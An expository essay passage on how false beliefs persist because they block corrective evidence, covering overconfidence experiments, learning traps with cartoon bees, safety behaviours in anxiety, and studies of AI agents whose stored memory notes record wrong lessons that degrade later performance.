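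| Overconfident, no new feedback | −3.1 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Underconfident, new feedback | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Underconfident, no new feedback | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Both groups behaved as the model predicts. The overconfident men drifted further from the truth when they got more information, and their final error was 1.8 points larger than without it. The more a man overrated himself, the larger his final error was. The underconfident men overshot at first and then corrected about half of their error. Men who had judged their rank accurately found the number almost at once.

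The overconfident men probably didn't drift just because they were worse at the task, although most of them had scored badly on the intelligence test. The same men also did the control rounds, and they drifted only when their guesses affected their feedback. But four guesses is a small number, and the drift between the third and the fourth was too small to distinguish from chance.

The drift was also about 40% smaller than the theory predicted, largely because some men revised their opinion of themselves. By the end, 18% of those who had overrated themselves and 30% of those who had underrated themselves had an accurate view of their rank. The average overestimate fell from 29 percentile points to about 17. So the assumption that people never change their self-assessment is too strong, although almost 80% of the overconfident men remained overconfident.

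A year later, Götte and Kozakiewicz ran an ego-neutral version with 155 participants, in which the score depended on another man's test result. The shares roughly swapped, with 27% of those who had overrated the other man coming to an accurate view, compared with 18% of those who had underrated him. The difference in shares is statistically weak unless adjusted for the men's own test performance, but overconfident men's guesses also ended up about 1.1 points further from the number when their own intelligence was at stake.

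Some self-defeating learning remained even in the ego-neutral version, so a wrong assumption is enough to start it. Pride seems to make people slower to give the assumption up, but it can also help, as it did for the men who had underrated themselves and were glad to be corrected. FernUni's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* briefly describes a larger experiment that found a similar pattern in a simulated labour market. Overconfident participants blamed poor early earnings on low returns to effort, and then worked less.

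### When someone suggests a better explanation

Nobody in the manager's office has told her that she might be overrating herself, and hearing it might not change her mind. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) shows that a false model can survive a fair comparison with the true one.

Ba's agent uses one model at a time but compares it with a rival. She switches to the rival when everything she has seen is sufficiently more probable under it than under her current model, for example ten times as probable. She can switch back by the same rule.

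In one example, a worker chooses an effort of 0, 1, 2 or 3. His output is the sum of his effort and ability, multiplied by the return to effort, and his payoff is his output minus half the square of his effort. His ability is 1 and the return is 2, so his best effort is 2, which gives him a payoff of (2 + 1) × 2 − 2 = 4. But he believes that his ability is 3 and has come to think that the return is only 1, so he chooses an effort of 1. He expects an output of (1 + 3) × 1 = 4, and his actual output is the same, (1 + 1) × 2 = 4.

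Now a colleague suggests that he overrates himself. The worker considers a rival model in which his ability is 1 and the return is 2. This model is correct, but like his own, it predicts an output of 4 at an effort of 1. Each new result is equally likely under both models, so he has no reason to switch. An effort of 2 would show which model is right, because his predicts an output of 5 and the correct one predicts 6. But he thinks the extra effort would lower his earnings from 3.5 to 3.

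Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against every possible rival if, and only if, it can lead the agent to settle into behaviour whose results it predicts perfectly. Whether it does survive depends on what the agent believed at the start. Suppose the worker had originally given a return of 1 only a 5% chance, leaving 95% on returns that turned out not to fit. By the time he had settled on an effort of 1, the correct rival would have made the whole record at least 20 times as probable as his own model did. With a threshold of ten, he would have switched at least once. If he had started at 25%, the ratio could have stayed near 4, and he might never have switched.

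Ba concludes that anyone who wants to change a person's model should offer an alternative early, before the person is sure of the details. A separate source of evidence also helps. If the worker gets regular performance reviews that depend only on his ability, he can't explain them away by changing his estimate of the return to effort, so some rival model could replace his.

Ba also finds that overconfidence is more likely to persist than underconfidence, for much the same reason that it does more damage in the manager's case. This could help explain why overconfidence is common even if people get no pleasure from it. A later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, adds that a simple wrong model with firm expectations can be more robust than a correct one, because a model that allows for more possibilities has to spread probability across all of them.

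### What a model tells people to ignore

Ba's worker weighs every result he gets, but real people notice only a little of what happens around them, and their beliefs affect what they notice. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) explores what follows if people ignore whatever their model implies is useless.

Their leading example is a patient who often takes a cold medicine. She is unsure how often she recovers quickly with it, but is certain that she rarely does without it, so she tracks her treated colds and ignores untreated ones. Suppose half of all her colds clear up quickly with or without the medicine, but she believes that only 10% do without it. She correctly learns that 50% of treated colds clear up quickly, and concludes that the medicine raises her chances by 40 percentage points. If a quick recovery is worth £100 to her, she will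 gladly pay £10 each time for the medicine, even though it has no effect.

The woman with the cold remedy treated every cold, so she had no untreated ones to compare. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues give their patient better evidence. The patient can see how a friend who makes the opposite choice gets on with each cold, and she could work out that the medicine is useless by comparing the two. She doesn't compare them because she thinks she already knows the answer.

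A smaller mistake might not last as long. Suppose she is unsure whether an eighth or a quarter of untreated colds clear up quickly, and the answer would affect whether the medicine was worth buying. She now has a reason to count them. If ten of the first twenty clear up quickly, that result is about 18 times as probable if the true rate is a half as it is if the rate is a quarter, and the ratio will keep growing as she counts more colds. She started counting to choose between two rates, but the count gives her evidence that both are wrong. A wrong belief therefore lasts longer when the person holding it is certain than when she is unsure, even if the unsure person's estimate is closer to the truth.

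Some experimental evidence supports this. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite a study in which people repeatedly made a prediction and tended to neglect base rates, like someone who reads a positive test result and forgets how rare the disease is. Although everyone had access to plenty of feedback, participants who were told some of the relevant probabilities were less likely to correct their mistake than those who had to learn them from experience. The participants who knew less had paid more attention to the results. This is also one reason a newcomer can spot an error that everyone else has missed.

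The theory assumes that people can fail to notice things in plain view, and experiments show that they can. In one, people counting basketball passes in a film often failed to see someone in a gorilla suit walk across the court. In a later one, many experienced radiologists searching lung scans for small growths missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average growth, even when they looked straight at it. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues think that patterns spread over many events are even easier to miss. For example, a patient may notice each time she gets over a cold without medicine but never count those recoveries.

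The results that people do track can still sometimes expose the error. A man who wrongly thinks he has found a cure for baldness will eventually notice that he is still bald, but one who wrongly thinks he has a cure for colds will never see it fail, because colds end on their own.

### Seaweed and bagels

The clearest case from working life comes from a 2014 study of Indonesian seaweed farmers by Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein. As Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe it, the farmers persistently failed to choose the best size for their pods, the pieces of seaweed they planted, because they wrongly thought size didn't matter. They had experience, a direct stake in the harvest and rich data that could have corrected their belief, but a farmer who thinks size is irrelevant has no reason to compare the harvests from large and small pods.

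In Steven Levitt's study of a bagel business, the owner, a trained economist, chose sensible quantities to deliver but consistently set the wrong prices. Levitt discovered this from the owner's records, so a shortage of data can't have been the whole problem. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest that the owner got quantities right but not prices because of what he needed to track. Misjudging how many bagels people would buy at his usual price would make his profits differ from his forecast, but misjudging how many they would buy at another price would not, even if that mistake lost him more money.

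### Leaving things out and putting too much in

The farmers left pod size out of their model. A farmer could make the opposite mistake and believe that the phase of the moon affects his harvest when it doesn't. If he isn't sure how much it matters, he will want to record which harvests began under a full moon, and he will see from his records that they were no better than the rest, whereas a farmer who ignores pod size keeps no records that could correct him.

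Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues show that this holds quite generally. When conditions stay the same over time, a person can go on believing a model that leaves out a useful signal or a possible outcome, whatever their goals are. If the model instead draws needless distinctions or allows for outcomes that never happen, the person can discover the error whenever they have a reason to find out how much the distinction matters. This could explain why people more often lump together things they should separate than keep up a pointless separation. The exception is someone who is already certain of the size of an imaginary effect, such as a farmer who is sure that a full moon adds a tenth to his harvest and so has no reason to check.

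The drug experiments described earlier don't fit this theory well. The drug was useless, so the students had no need to distinguish between treated and untreated patients, yet many of them kept doing so. By the end, they were predicting recovery for untreated patients at close to the true rate. This suggests that they had learned from the evidence, and weren't certain from the start that few people recover without treatment, as the patient with the cold medicine was. They kept crediting the drug because they didn't use what they had learned when they judged it, whereas the theory assumes that people always use the information they consider relevant.

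## Why does the correcting evidence never reach the agent?

The students who overrated a useless drug saw plenty of untreated patients but didn't use that evidence. The walker who crosses the road whenever she sees her neighbour's dog gets no new evidence, because her belief leads her to avoid the encounters that could correct it.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the *hot stove effect* after this kind of learning. They explored whether learning from experience could produce the risk aversion and resistance to change that people usually attribute to the character of a person or organisation.

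Suppose a café serves a good lunch two days out of three. A hundred office workers try it, and each keeps going back until her bad lunches outnumber her good ones. About a third give up after the first visit. Others quit later, and in the long run about half of the hundred give up on a café they would usually have enjoyed. They remember more bad lunches than good ones, and they won't have any more lunches there that could change their minds. The other half keep eating there and end up with an accurate opinion.

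Now suppose the café serves a good lunch only one day in three. Some people are lucky at first and overrate it, but that makes them go back, and sooner or later they all learn that it is usually bad and stop going. By contrast, half the customers of a good café go on believing that it is usually bad.

### Going less often

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even when an agent samples a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. For example, a firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when it runs short of candidates.

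In his example, an option's payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice. If the average of those two payoffs is positive, she tries it ten more times. If it is negative, she tries it only once more. She then averages all the payoffs she has seen. Across many such learners, the mean of these final averages is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

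Suppose her first two tries average +1, for a total of 2. Ten more tries will add nothing on average, so she should end up at about 2/12, or 0.17. If her first two tries average −1, one more try leaves her at about −2/3, or −0.67. Later evidence dilutes a good first impression much more than a bad one. If she makes *k* tries at first, then *h* more after a good start or *l* more after a bad one, the average error is

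−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. More variable payoffs make the error larger, and more tries make it smaller. With 100 further tries after a good start and 10 after a bad one, it would be only −0.04. Reduced sampling delays the correction, whereas complete avoidance prevents it.

This learner is arguably careless, because she trusts an average of three tries as much as an average of twelve. A Bayesian would trust the smaller sample less. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners are not too pessimistic on average, but that when payoffs and priors are normally distributed, most of them still end up with estimates below their prior mean.

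The cafés show how both can be true. Suppose half the cafés in a town are good, like the first café above, and half are poor, like the second. A visitor starts out 50% sure that any given café is good. If her first lunch is bad, she should lower this to 33%, and she doesn't return. If it is good, she raises it to 67% and keeps returning until she knows whether the café is good. Half of all visitors will stop at 33%, a third will become sure their café is good, and a sixth will become sure it is poor. Two thirds of all visitors therefore end up more pessimistic than they began, although their average confidence is still 50%.

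Visitors who stopped going when they put the chance that the café was good at 33% were correct, because a third of them did walk away from a good café. They never find out which of them did. The belief becomes false and self-sealing when a visitor to a good café rounds 33% down to "that place is no good".

Denrell considers the experimental support for the effect good, and cites research that uses it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People learn whether a stranger is trustworthy only if they trust him, so they can discover that their trust was a mistake but not that their distrust was. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, are less confident about the laboratory evidence. They say the effect has been surprisingly hard to produce with a single option whose payoffs vary by chance. They got clearer results with options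 that have several features and payoffs that don't depend on chance.

### Friendly and dangerous bees

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied what they call learning traps, false beliefs that stay stable even after extensive experience. Their participants played beekeepers who met cartoon bees one at a time and chose whether to approach each one for honey. The bees differed in four ways, such as having spots or stripes and two legs or six. Two of these features determined what a bee paid, for example:

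| | Two legs | Six legs |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | +1 | +1 |
| Spotted | +1 | −3 |

A player who left a bee alone got 0 points and didn't find out what it would have paid.

Each set of 16 bees included four of each kind in the table. A player who has learned the right rule avoids only the spotted bees with six legs, so she approaches the other 12 and earns 12 points. A player who avoids all spotted bees approaches the eight striped ones and earns 8. That is still much better than approaching every bee, which would earn 12 points and lose 12. Every bee she approaches earns her a point, as she expects, and she learns nothing about the bees she avoids, so she could play a thousand rounds without seeing anything that contradicts her rule.

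She could find her mistake by trying a spotted bee with two legs. She would lose 3 points if the bee was dangerous, but if it was safe she would gain a point from it and from every later bee of that kind. With 24 such bees still to come, the test is worth making if she thinks there is more than an 11% chance that they are safe. With only four to come, the chance would have to be above 43%.

This calculation assumes that she still notices the legs. Rich and Gureckis think that after a few early stings, people concentrate on whichever feature seems to explain them and stop attending to the rest. A player who sees only spots and stripes would treat spotted bees as a single kind that gains her 1 point half the time and loses her 3 the other half. She would lose 1 point on average, so trying several more would seem to confirm that she should stay away.

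They tested this account with a computer model of how people learn categories, using a similar payoff scheme. The model fell into the trap when it shifted its attention towards useful features and got feedback only on the bees it approached. It escaped when it got feedback on every bee, and also when it got the same amount of feedback as before but on bees chosen at random. The trapped model therefore got enough feedback, but none on the bees that would have corrected it.

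### How many people fall in

The experimenters count a player as following a rule if nearly all of her choices fit it, usually at least 15 out of 16. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 45% of the participants in the 2018 experiments settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20% found the right one. When Budiono and colleagues repeated the task, about half settled on a one-feature rule. The figure was 39% in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) and 32% in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues).

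Most players in the 2018 experiments found the right rule if they also learned what the bees they avoided would have paid. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, made the same comparison, with 75 people in each of these groups:

| | Right rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
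| Feedback on every bee | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Feedback only on bees approached | 48% | 21% | 31% |

Liu and Hayes found the lowest share of trapped players among the five experiments. They used bees with three features, while the other teams used four, so people may be more likely to get trapped when they have more features to track. The experiments also differed in other ways, though.

Liu and colleagues also varied the order of the first 24 bees. When the order was random, 21% of players ended up trapped. That share doubled to 43% when players met dangerous bees while one safe kind had yet to appear, so that a single feature seemed to separate safe from dangerous. Showing players every safe kind before the first dangerous one brought no improvement over the random order, with 29% trapped. When players got feedback on every bee, the order hardly mattered, and no more than 8% ended up trapped.

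More practice doesn't seem to help. In the second experiment by Budiono and colleagues, 19 trapped players met another 64 bees by themselves, and none found the right rule. With so few players, the true rate of escape could still be as high as 15%. Some trapped players did escape after watching someone else's choices.

When Li and colleagues reversed the payoffs, so that three kinds of bee cost a point and the fourth paid 3, players who got feedback only on the bees they approached were much more likely to find the right rule. The researchers attribute this to losses making people pay more attention, but there may be a simpler reason. A one-feature rule makes a player too bold in the reversed game. If she approaches all spotted bees, she loses a point on half of them, and these repeated losses show her the mistake, as in the café example. In the original game, a one-feature rule made her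 too cautious, so she got no feedback on the good bees she avoided.

Young children also explore more than adults. Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, gave a similar task to four- and five-year-olds and to adults, and the children were less likely to fall into the trap.

### Two identical bags

The bee players misjudged real differences between bees, but people can also keep preferring one of two identical options. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw coloured balls from two bags with identical contents, in which three quarters of the balls were one colour. In the first 16 draws, the experimenters showed 12 balls from one bag and 4 from the other. Participants linked the bag they saw most with the colour they saw most, as people tend to do, although both bags had produced the colours in the same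 proportions.

Participants then learned which colour mattered and made 84 draws of their own. In the first experiment, with 300 people, one colour won 10 points. In the second, with 301, one colour lost 10 points. The other colour did nothing in both experiments. The table shows how much more likely participants thought the common colour was from one bag than from the other, where the correct answer is 0.

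| | Before the 84 draws | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wins possible and common | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Wins possible but rare | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Losses possible but rare | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Losses possible and common | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Only the people who faced rare losses still had a bias distinguishable from zero. In earlier experiments by Chris Harris and colleagues, each draw either won or lost points. The planted preference lasted to the end when three quarters of the draws won, but when three quarters lost, people tried both bags about equally and corrected their mistake. People who are doing well with their favourite bag have much less reason to try the other one than people who keep losing.

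The new experiments give weak evidence that the threat of a loss matters as well as how often things go well. The remaining bias was 0.04 when wins were common and 0.07 when losses were rare, and with about 150 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be chance. Vanlooy and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly, and add that the prize of 10 points instead of nothing may have been too small to make people stick with a favourite.

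The people who faced rare losses were not short of evidence either. They drew from the bag they were supposed to prefer 60% of the time and from the other bag about 34 times. Some may have hardly touched the other bag, but on average their choices were less lopsided than they would be if a lack of evidence were the only cause. Vanlooy and colleagues suspect that how people interpret the harmless draws also matters. Someone who expects to lose often, but doesn't, may credit her choice of bag.

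### Precautions that take the credit

A fear normally fades when someone repeatedly meets what she fears and comes to no harm, which psychologists call *extinction*. The clinical psychologist Paul Salkovskis used the term *safety behaviour* for an act meant to prevent a feared outcome, such as carrying anxiety pills everywhere. The person enters the situation and nothing bad happens, but she thinks her precaution is the reason, so her fear remains. Peter Lovibond and his colleagues called this *protection from extinction*.

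Suppose the walker stops crossing the road and instead carries a whistle meant to calm dogs. She is still 90% sure that the dog is dangerous, and 80% sure that the whistle works on dangerous dogs. She expects a dangerous dog to be calm at 95% of meetings if the whistle works, the same rate as a harmless dog, and at only 50% if it doesn't.

After ten calm meetings, she can rule out the combination of a dangerous dog and a useless whistle. But a dangerous dog with a working whistle would explain the calm meetings just as well as a harmless dog would, so her confidence that the dog is dangerous falls only from 90% to 88%, and further calm meetings won't lower it. Meanwhile, her confidence that the whistle works rises from 80% to 98%, even if the whistle does nothing and the dog is harmless.

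In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) adapted a method of Lovibond's to study such precautions. In their first experiment, 20 people, mostly psychology students, learned that a blue lamp on a screen meant an electric shock was coming. They could cancel the shock by clicking a red button. As they used the button, they rated the lamp as less and less dangerous. When the researchers took the button away, the ratings jumped back to about where they had been before it appeared. People had correctly learned that they were safe while they clicked, but they still thought the lamp itself was dangerous.

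By then the researchers had switched off the shocks, and without the button, people gradually learned that the lamp was harmless. When the button came back, many people clicked it again, although they had just seen the lamp come on at least eight times without a shock. When the button disappeared again, their danger ratings rose. Clicking has no drawback, so people have little reason to find out whether they still need it. This is one reason therapists who use exposure usually ask patients to give up their precautions too.

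### What avoidance can't explain

Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues argue in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018) that avoidance explains only part of anxiety disorders. Avoidance can slow the loss of a false fear, but it can't make the fear grow.

Nobody takes a precaution every time, especially while a fear is still developing. Sometimes a person forgets or has no chance to, and because the situation is in fact safe, nothing bad happens. She should then think it a little safer. When she does take the precaution, at worst she learns nothing, so her fear should sometimes fall and never rise.

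Moutoussis and colleagues prove the middle step with Bayes' rule. Let S be the person's prior probability that the situation is safe, and let *r* be the probability that a dangerous situation would pass off harmlessly this time. A safe situation always passes off harmlessly, so after one harmless encounter without a precaution, the probability that it is safe becomes

S / (S + r(1 − S))

This is greater than S whenever *r* is below 1 and S is strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if S is 10% and *r* is 80%, S rises to 12%. Someone who drops her guard once in every 20 encounters would move very slowly, but always in the right direction, reaching 25% after 100 encounters and 91% after 400.

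Rodents do seem to lose a fear in this way. In one experiment, a shock followed a light by about ten seconds, and at first the animals had no way to avoid it. The experimenters then switched off the shocks and, at the same time, let the animals jump over a barrier to safety. Over the first 20 trials the animals learned to jump sooner. They went on jumping for many more trials, but now and then one jumped a little late and no shock came. Their jumps gradually came later, and after 270 trials they were staying put past the moment when the shock used to arrive. Anxiety disorders don't seem to fade like this, which suggests that something besides avoidance helps to maintain them.

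The argument is compatible with the hot stove effect, where most learners became more pessimistic. Moutoussis and colleagues assume that the feared event never happens, whereas the people who gave up on the café had eaten a bad lunch. If a harmless dog that lunges at one meeting in twenty happened to lunge at the first, that bad luck would take a walker from 50% to 91% sure that it was dangerous. Avoiding the dog afterwards would keep her at 91%. Similarly, in the two-bag experiments, the average bias shrank in all four groups, and selective drawing at most slowed the decline.

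The rise in danger ratings when the button disappeared a second time looks like a better counterexample, since nobody had received a shock in the meantime. But people may have taken the button's return as a sign that the shocks were back on. If so, they were reacting to new evidence, even if it was misleading.

A fear can grow without any harm only if the person counts harmless events as evidence of danger. Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that people do this by treating such events as near misses. Gamblers are known to do something similar. A man who needs a 6 and rolls a 5 may feel that he nearly won and that a 6 is on its way, although the next roll doesn't depend on this one. A socially anxious woman whom nobody mocks in a coffee shop may likewise remember how anxious she felt there and decide that she only just escaped being mocked.

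Her fear can grow even if she doesn't see every harmless visit as a near miss. Suppose each ordinary harmless visit multiplies the odds she assigns to danger by 0.8, and each supposed near miss doubles them. Her fear will grow if she sees more than about a quarter of her visits as near misses.

Near misses alone wouldn't sustain her belief if she gave proper weight to the innocent explanation, that she felt anxious because she is an anxious person in a safe place. Moutoussis and colleagues think anxiety keeps her attention on the threat, so she leaves this explanation out when she updates her belief. In the formula, this amounts to setting S to zero, and no number of harmless visits can then raise S. This is still a hypothesis, and they propose experiments to test it.

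A fear could also grow while a person avoids what they fear. Rich and Gureckis mention research suggesting that when people get no feedback, they may store the outcome they expected as if it had happened. A walker who did this would add an imaginary lunge to her memory each time she crossed the road. Their 2015 experiment with bees, in which 25% of the hives were dangerous, gives a hint of this. Players who had feedback on every hive estimated on average that 28% were dangerous, while those who had feedback only on the hives they approached estimated 36%. By the end, the second group hardly ever approached a dangerous hive, so recent stings alone can't explain their high estimate. They may have counted hives they avoided as dangerous. However, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and the estimate could also have been high because stings are easier to remember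 than honey.

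## Do AI agents record wrong lessons and keep acting on them?

Some AI agents write their conclusions in text files, so researchers can read the files, delete a sentence and see whether the agent behaves differently. A psychologist can't directly check whether a walker adds an imaginary lunge to her memory each time she crosses the road.

These agents run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called its weights, which then stay fixed in most of the systems described here. The agent learns by keeping notes instead. After it attempts a task, the system saves a record of its actions and their results, and the model uses that record to write a short lesson, such as "heat the egg before you put it on the table". Before a later task, the system searches for relevant notes and adds them to the text the model reads. The agent acts on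 them, which produces a new record, and the process repeats. A *stored lesson* is a rule or summary that an agent writes after a task and consults in later ones.

Programs learned to rely on the wrong causes long before they kept notes. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described "causal confusion" in programs that learn by imitating people. If a dashboard light comes on whenever a human driver brakes, a program trained to copy the driver may learn to brake in response to the light.

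### A service that was only busy

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong lesson that prevents its own correction. An agent calls an online service several times, and every call times out because the service is temporarily limiting requests. The agent records that the service has failed and should be avoided. In later sessions it reads this note and avoids the service, so it never finds out that the service works again.

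The timeouts didn't justify that conclusion. Suppose the agent initially thinks the service is equally likely to be broken or just busy. Immediate retries will time out either way, so after five timeouts it should still think there's a 50% chance that the service is broken. A call an hour later would be much more informative. If a busy service would have recovered by then nine times out of ten, another timeout should make the agent 91% sure that the service is broken, and a success would prove that it isn't. But if the agent records only that the service is broken, it no longer has a reason to make the later call.

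Liao and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing error, and illustrate it with an example they didn't test experimentally. In that example the belief only persists, because the agent never receives contrary evidence that it could reinterpret as support. The same learning trap kept beekeepers away from harmless bees.

### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) looked at false beliefs that agents had formed by themselves. They put 13 copies of an agent on separate simulated islands for thirty hours each. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. They gave it no task, but its instructions described it as curious and easily bored. Every hour the island reset, and the agent kept only its files.

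The agents ran experiments and sometimes misread the results. One concluded that the ring flew farther because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The simulation has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared measurements that weren't comparable.

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 new agents that had the same model and empty notes. Experience mostly helped. For example, eight experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two new ones. But when the task was to build the tallest tower, the two groups did about equally well, and two experienced agents built towers only four blocks tall, shorter than any new agent's.

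Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had wrongly written in its files that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers copied agent 7 and erased every mention of this belief from the copy's files. They ran the original and the edited copy five times on each task, and the edited copy built significantly taller towers. Both versions played fresh rounds, so the difference can't be due to one unlucky hour.

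This is good evidence that a false note made the agent worse at a task. It doesn't show how the note got there, or whether agent 7 would have corrected it in another thirty hours. Cloos and colleagues infer that a false belief may persist once an agent has recorded it. This is plausible because an agent that throws its blocks seldom finds out how well placing them works. Their other example is weaker because it involves a missing technique, not a false belief. Agent 12 never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never stood on one, but the researchers didn't test agent 12 with better notes.

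They did test what happens when an agent loses a true note. Agent 2 had noted that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Without that note, it built two towers on average instead of six. Agent 1 had noted that a block flies higher when thrown in mid-jump. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point. On a different task, though, it got more objects up there without the note, apparently because it went back to placing them instead of throwing them. So a true lesson can also make an agent do worse, if the agent uses it where a slower method works better.

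Some agents corrected themselves. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that it couldn't place the rock, then tried again at a greater height and succeeded. Agent 10 checked its record of fifty juggling catches, saw that the catches had been too quick to be real, and cancelled the record. These agents had plenty of time and had been told to be curious. An agent with a job to finish might retest its notes less often.

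### How a deleted rule can come back

The researchers erased agent 7's belief from its log of events as well as from its list of lessons. Deleting only the lesson may not be enough, according to *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), because a wrong rule changes what the agent does, which changes the records from which the agent draws its next rules. The paper calls this *error reproduction*.

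Suppose an agent that does household tasks has a rule to search the cabinets before it uses the microwave. The microwave is in plain view, so the search wastes time, but the agent usually finishes the task anyway. After twenty tasks, it has records of twelve successes. Someone then deletes the rule. When the agent reads the twelve records to find out what the successes have in common, it sees the search in all of them and writes the rule again. It has no records of tasks done without the search, so, like the woman who treats every cold, it can't tell whether the search helped.

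Wang and colleagues tested different kinds of memory with three language models that anyone can download. The tasks were text versions of household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. After each round, the researchers froze its memory and measured its success on new tasks. The table shows the final success rates, averaged over the three models and three kinds of task:

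| What the agent kept | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, plus guidance that it wrote for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

Agents with stored rules did better on average than agents with no memory, despite the paper's title. But agents that kept both records and rules did worse than those that kept only records.

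Another comparison isolates the effect of storage more cleanly, because all the agents could write guidance for the task at hand but only some stored it afterwards. On household chores, storing it cut the success rate from 55% to 27% for Meta's Llama-4-Scout, and from 96% to 93% for the more capable Qwen3-Coder-Next. Storage also lowered both models' success rates on shopping tasks. This doesn't establish that wrong rules lead agents to write more wrong rules, since an agent could do badly just by rereading the same bad rule.

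To test whether bad rules lead to more bad rules, Wang and colleagues traced where each rule came from. They flagged a rule if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. They counted a newer rule as a descendant of an older one if the agent had retrieved the older rule during any of the tasks the newer one was based on. In most of the six settings they examined, descendants of flagged rules were more likely than other rules to be flagged. The largest gap was 55 percentage points.

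Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an association. Some rules may look bad because agents retrieve them for hard tasks, and their descendants would look bad for the same reason. The paper also doesn't report how many rules were in each group, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance. Researchers could test this directly by planting a wrong rule in some agents, deleting it later, and checking whether it came back more often than it appeared in agents that never had it.

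A separate test used planted wrong rules, but measured only their immediate effect. On 30 tasks using apps, the success rate was 23% with no rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones. Useful rules helped a lot, but the difference between no rules and wrong rules was about one task, so the test was too small to show whether wrong rules did any harm.

### Why weeding out bad rules is difficult

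An obvious remedy is to delete the rules that work badly, but the system needs a way to identify them. Wang and colleagues adapted an existing method called AutoRefine. Every two rounds, it deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the rules that the agent has used at least three times. A rule's score is roughly

(successes with the rule / uses of the rule) × log(1 + uses of the rule)

The formula leaves out tasks on which the agent didn't use the rule. Suppose an agent uses one rule on 20 easy tasks and succeeds at 16, and another on 20 hard tasks and succeeds at eight. The first rule scores twice as high. But if the agent would have succeeded at 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones without the rules, the first rule made no difference and the second doubled the agent's success rate. The contingency Δp is 0 for the first rule and 0.2 for the second, yet the system would delete the second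 one first.

Wang and colleagues compared agents using AutoRefine with agents that simply stored their rules. The AutoRefine agents did better in one of the six settings, equally well in another, and worse in four. The agents also differed in how they wrote and retrieved rules, so the scoring may not have caused the worse results. A better score would compare similar tasks with and without the rule, so the agent would sometimes have to leave out a rule it would otherwise use.

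### Good notes that get worse

Wang's agents learned from their own attempts, which included mistakes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's notes go wrong even when it learns from correct solutions.

One experiment used 19 visual puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already solved without notes. The model went through them one at a time, saw the correct solution to each, and updated its notes after every puzzle. After ten rounds of this, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles when it used its notes. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one after 50 rounds.

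Choosing puzzles the model had already solved can exaggerate the drop, because it may have solved some of them by luck. In a larger repeat, Zhang and colleagues ran the procedure ten times on 33 puzzles, and average success fell from 55% after the first round of note-taking to 38.5% after the tenth. The way the puzzles were chosen can't explain a decline between those two rounds.

In its notes, the model wrongly combined lessons from different kinds of puzzle or left out the conditions under which a lesson applied. When it saw many puzzles of one kind, it wrote rules that fitted those examples but failed on simple variations. In a simulated online shop, one stored routine kept sending the agent to the next page of results when it should have bought something. Deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate.

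To find out which part of the process did the damage, the researchers restricted what the model could do when it updated its notes:

| How the model handled new solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Added notes and rewrote old ones | 43.2% |
| Added notes, and could see old ones but not change them | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but didn't rewrite any | 64.0% |
| Added notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
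| Kept the raw solutions and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

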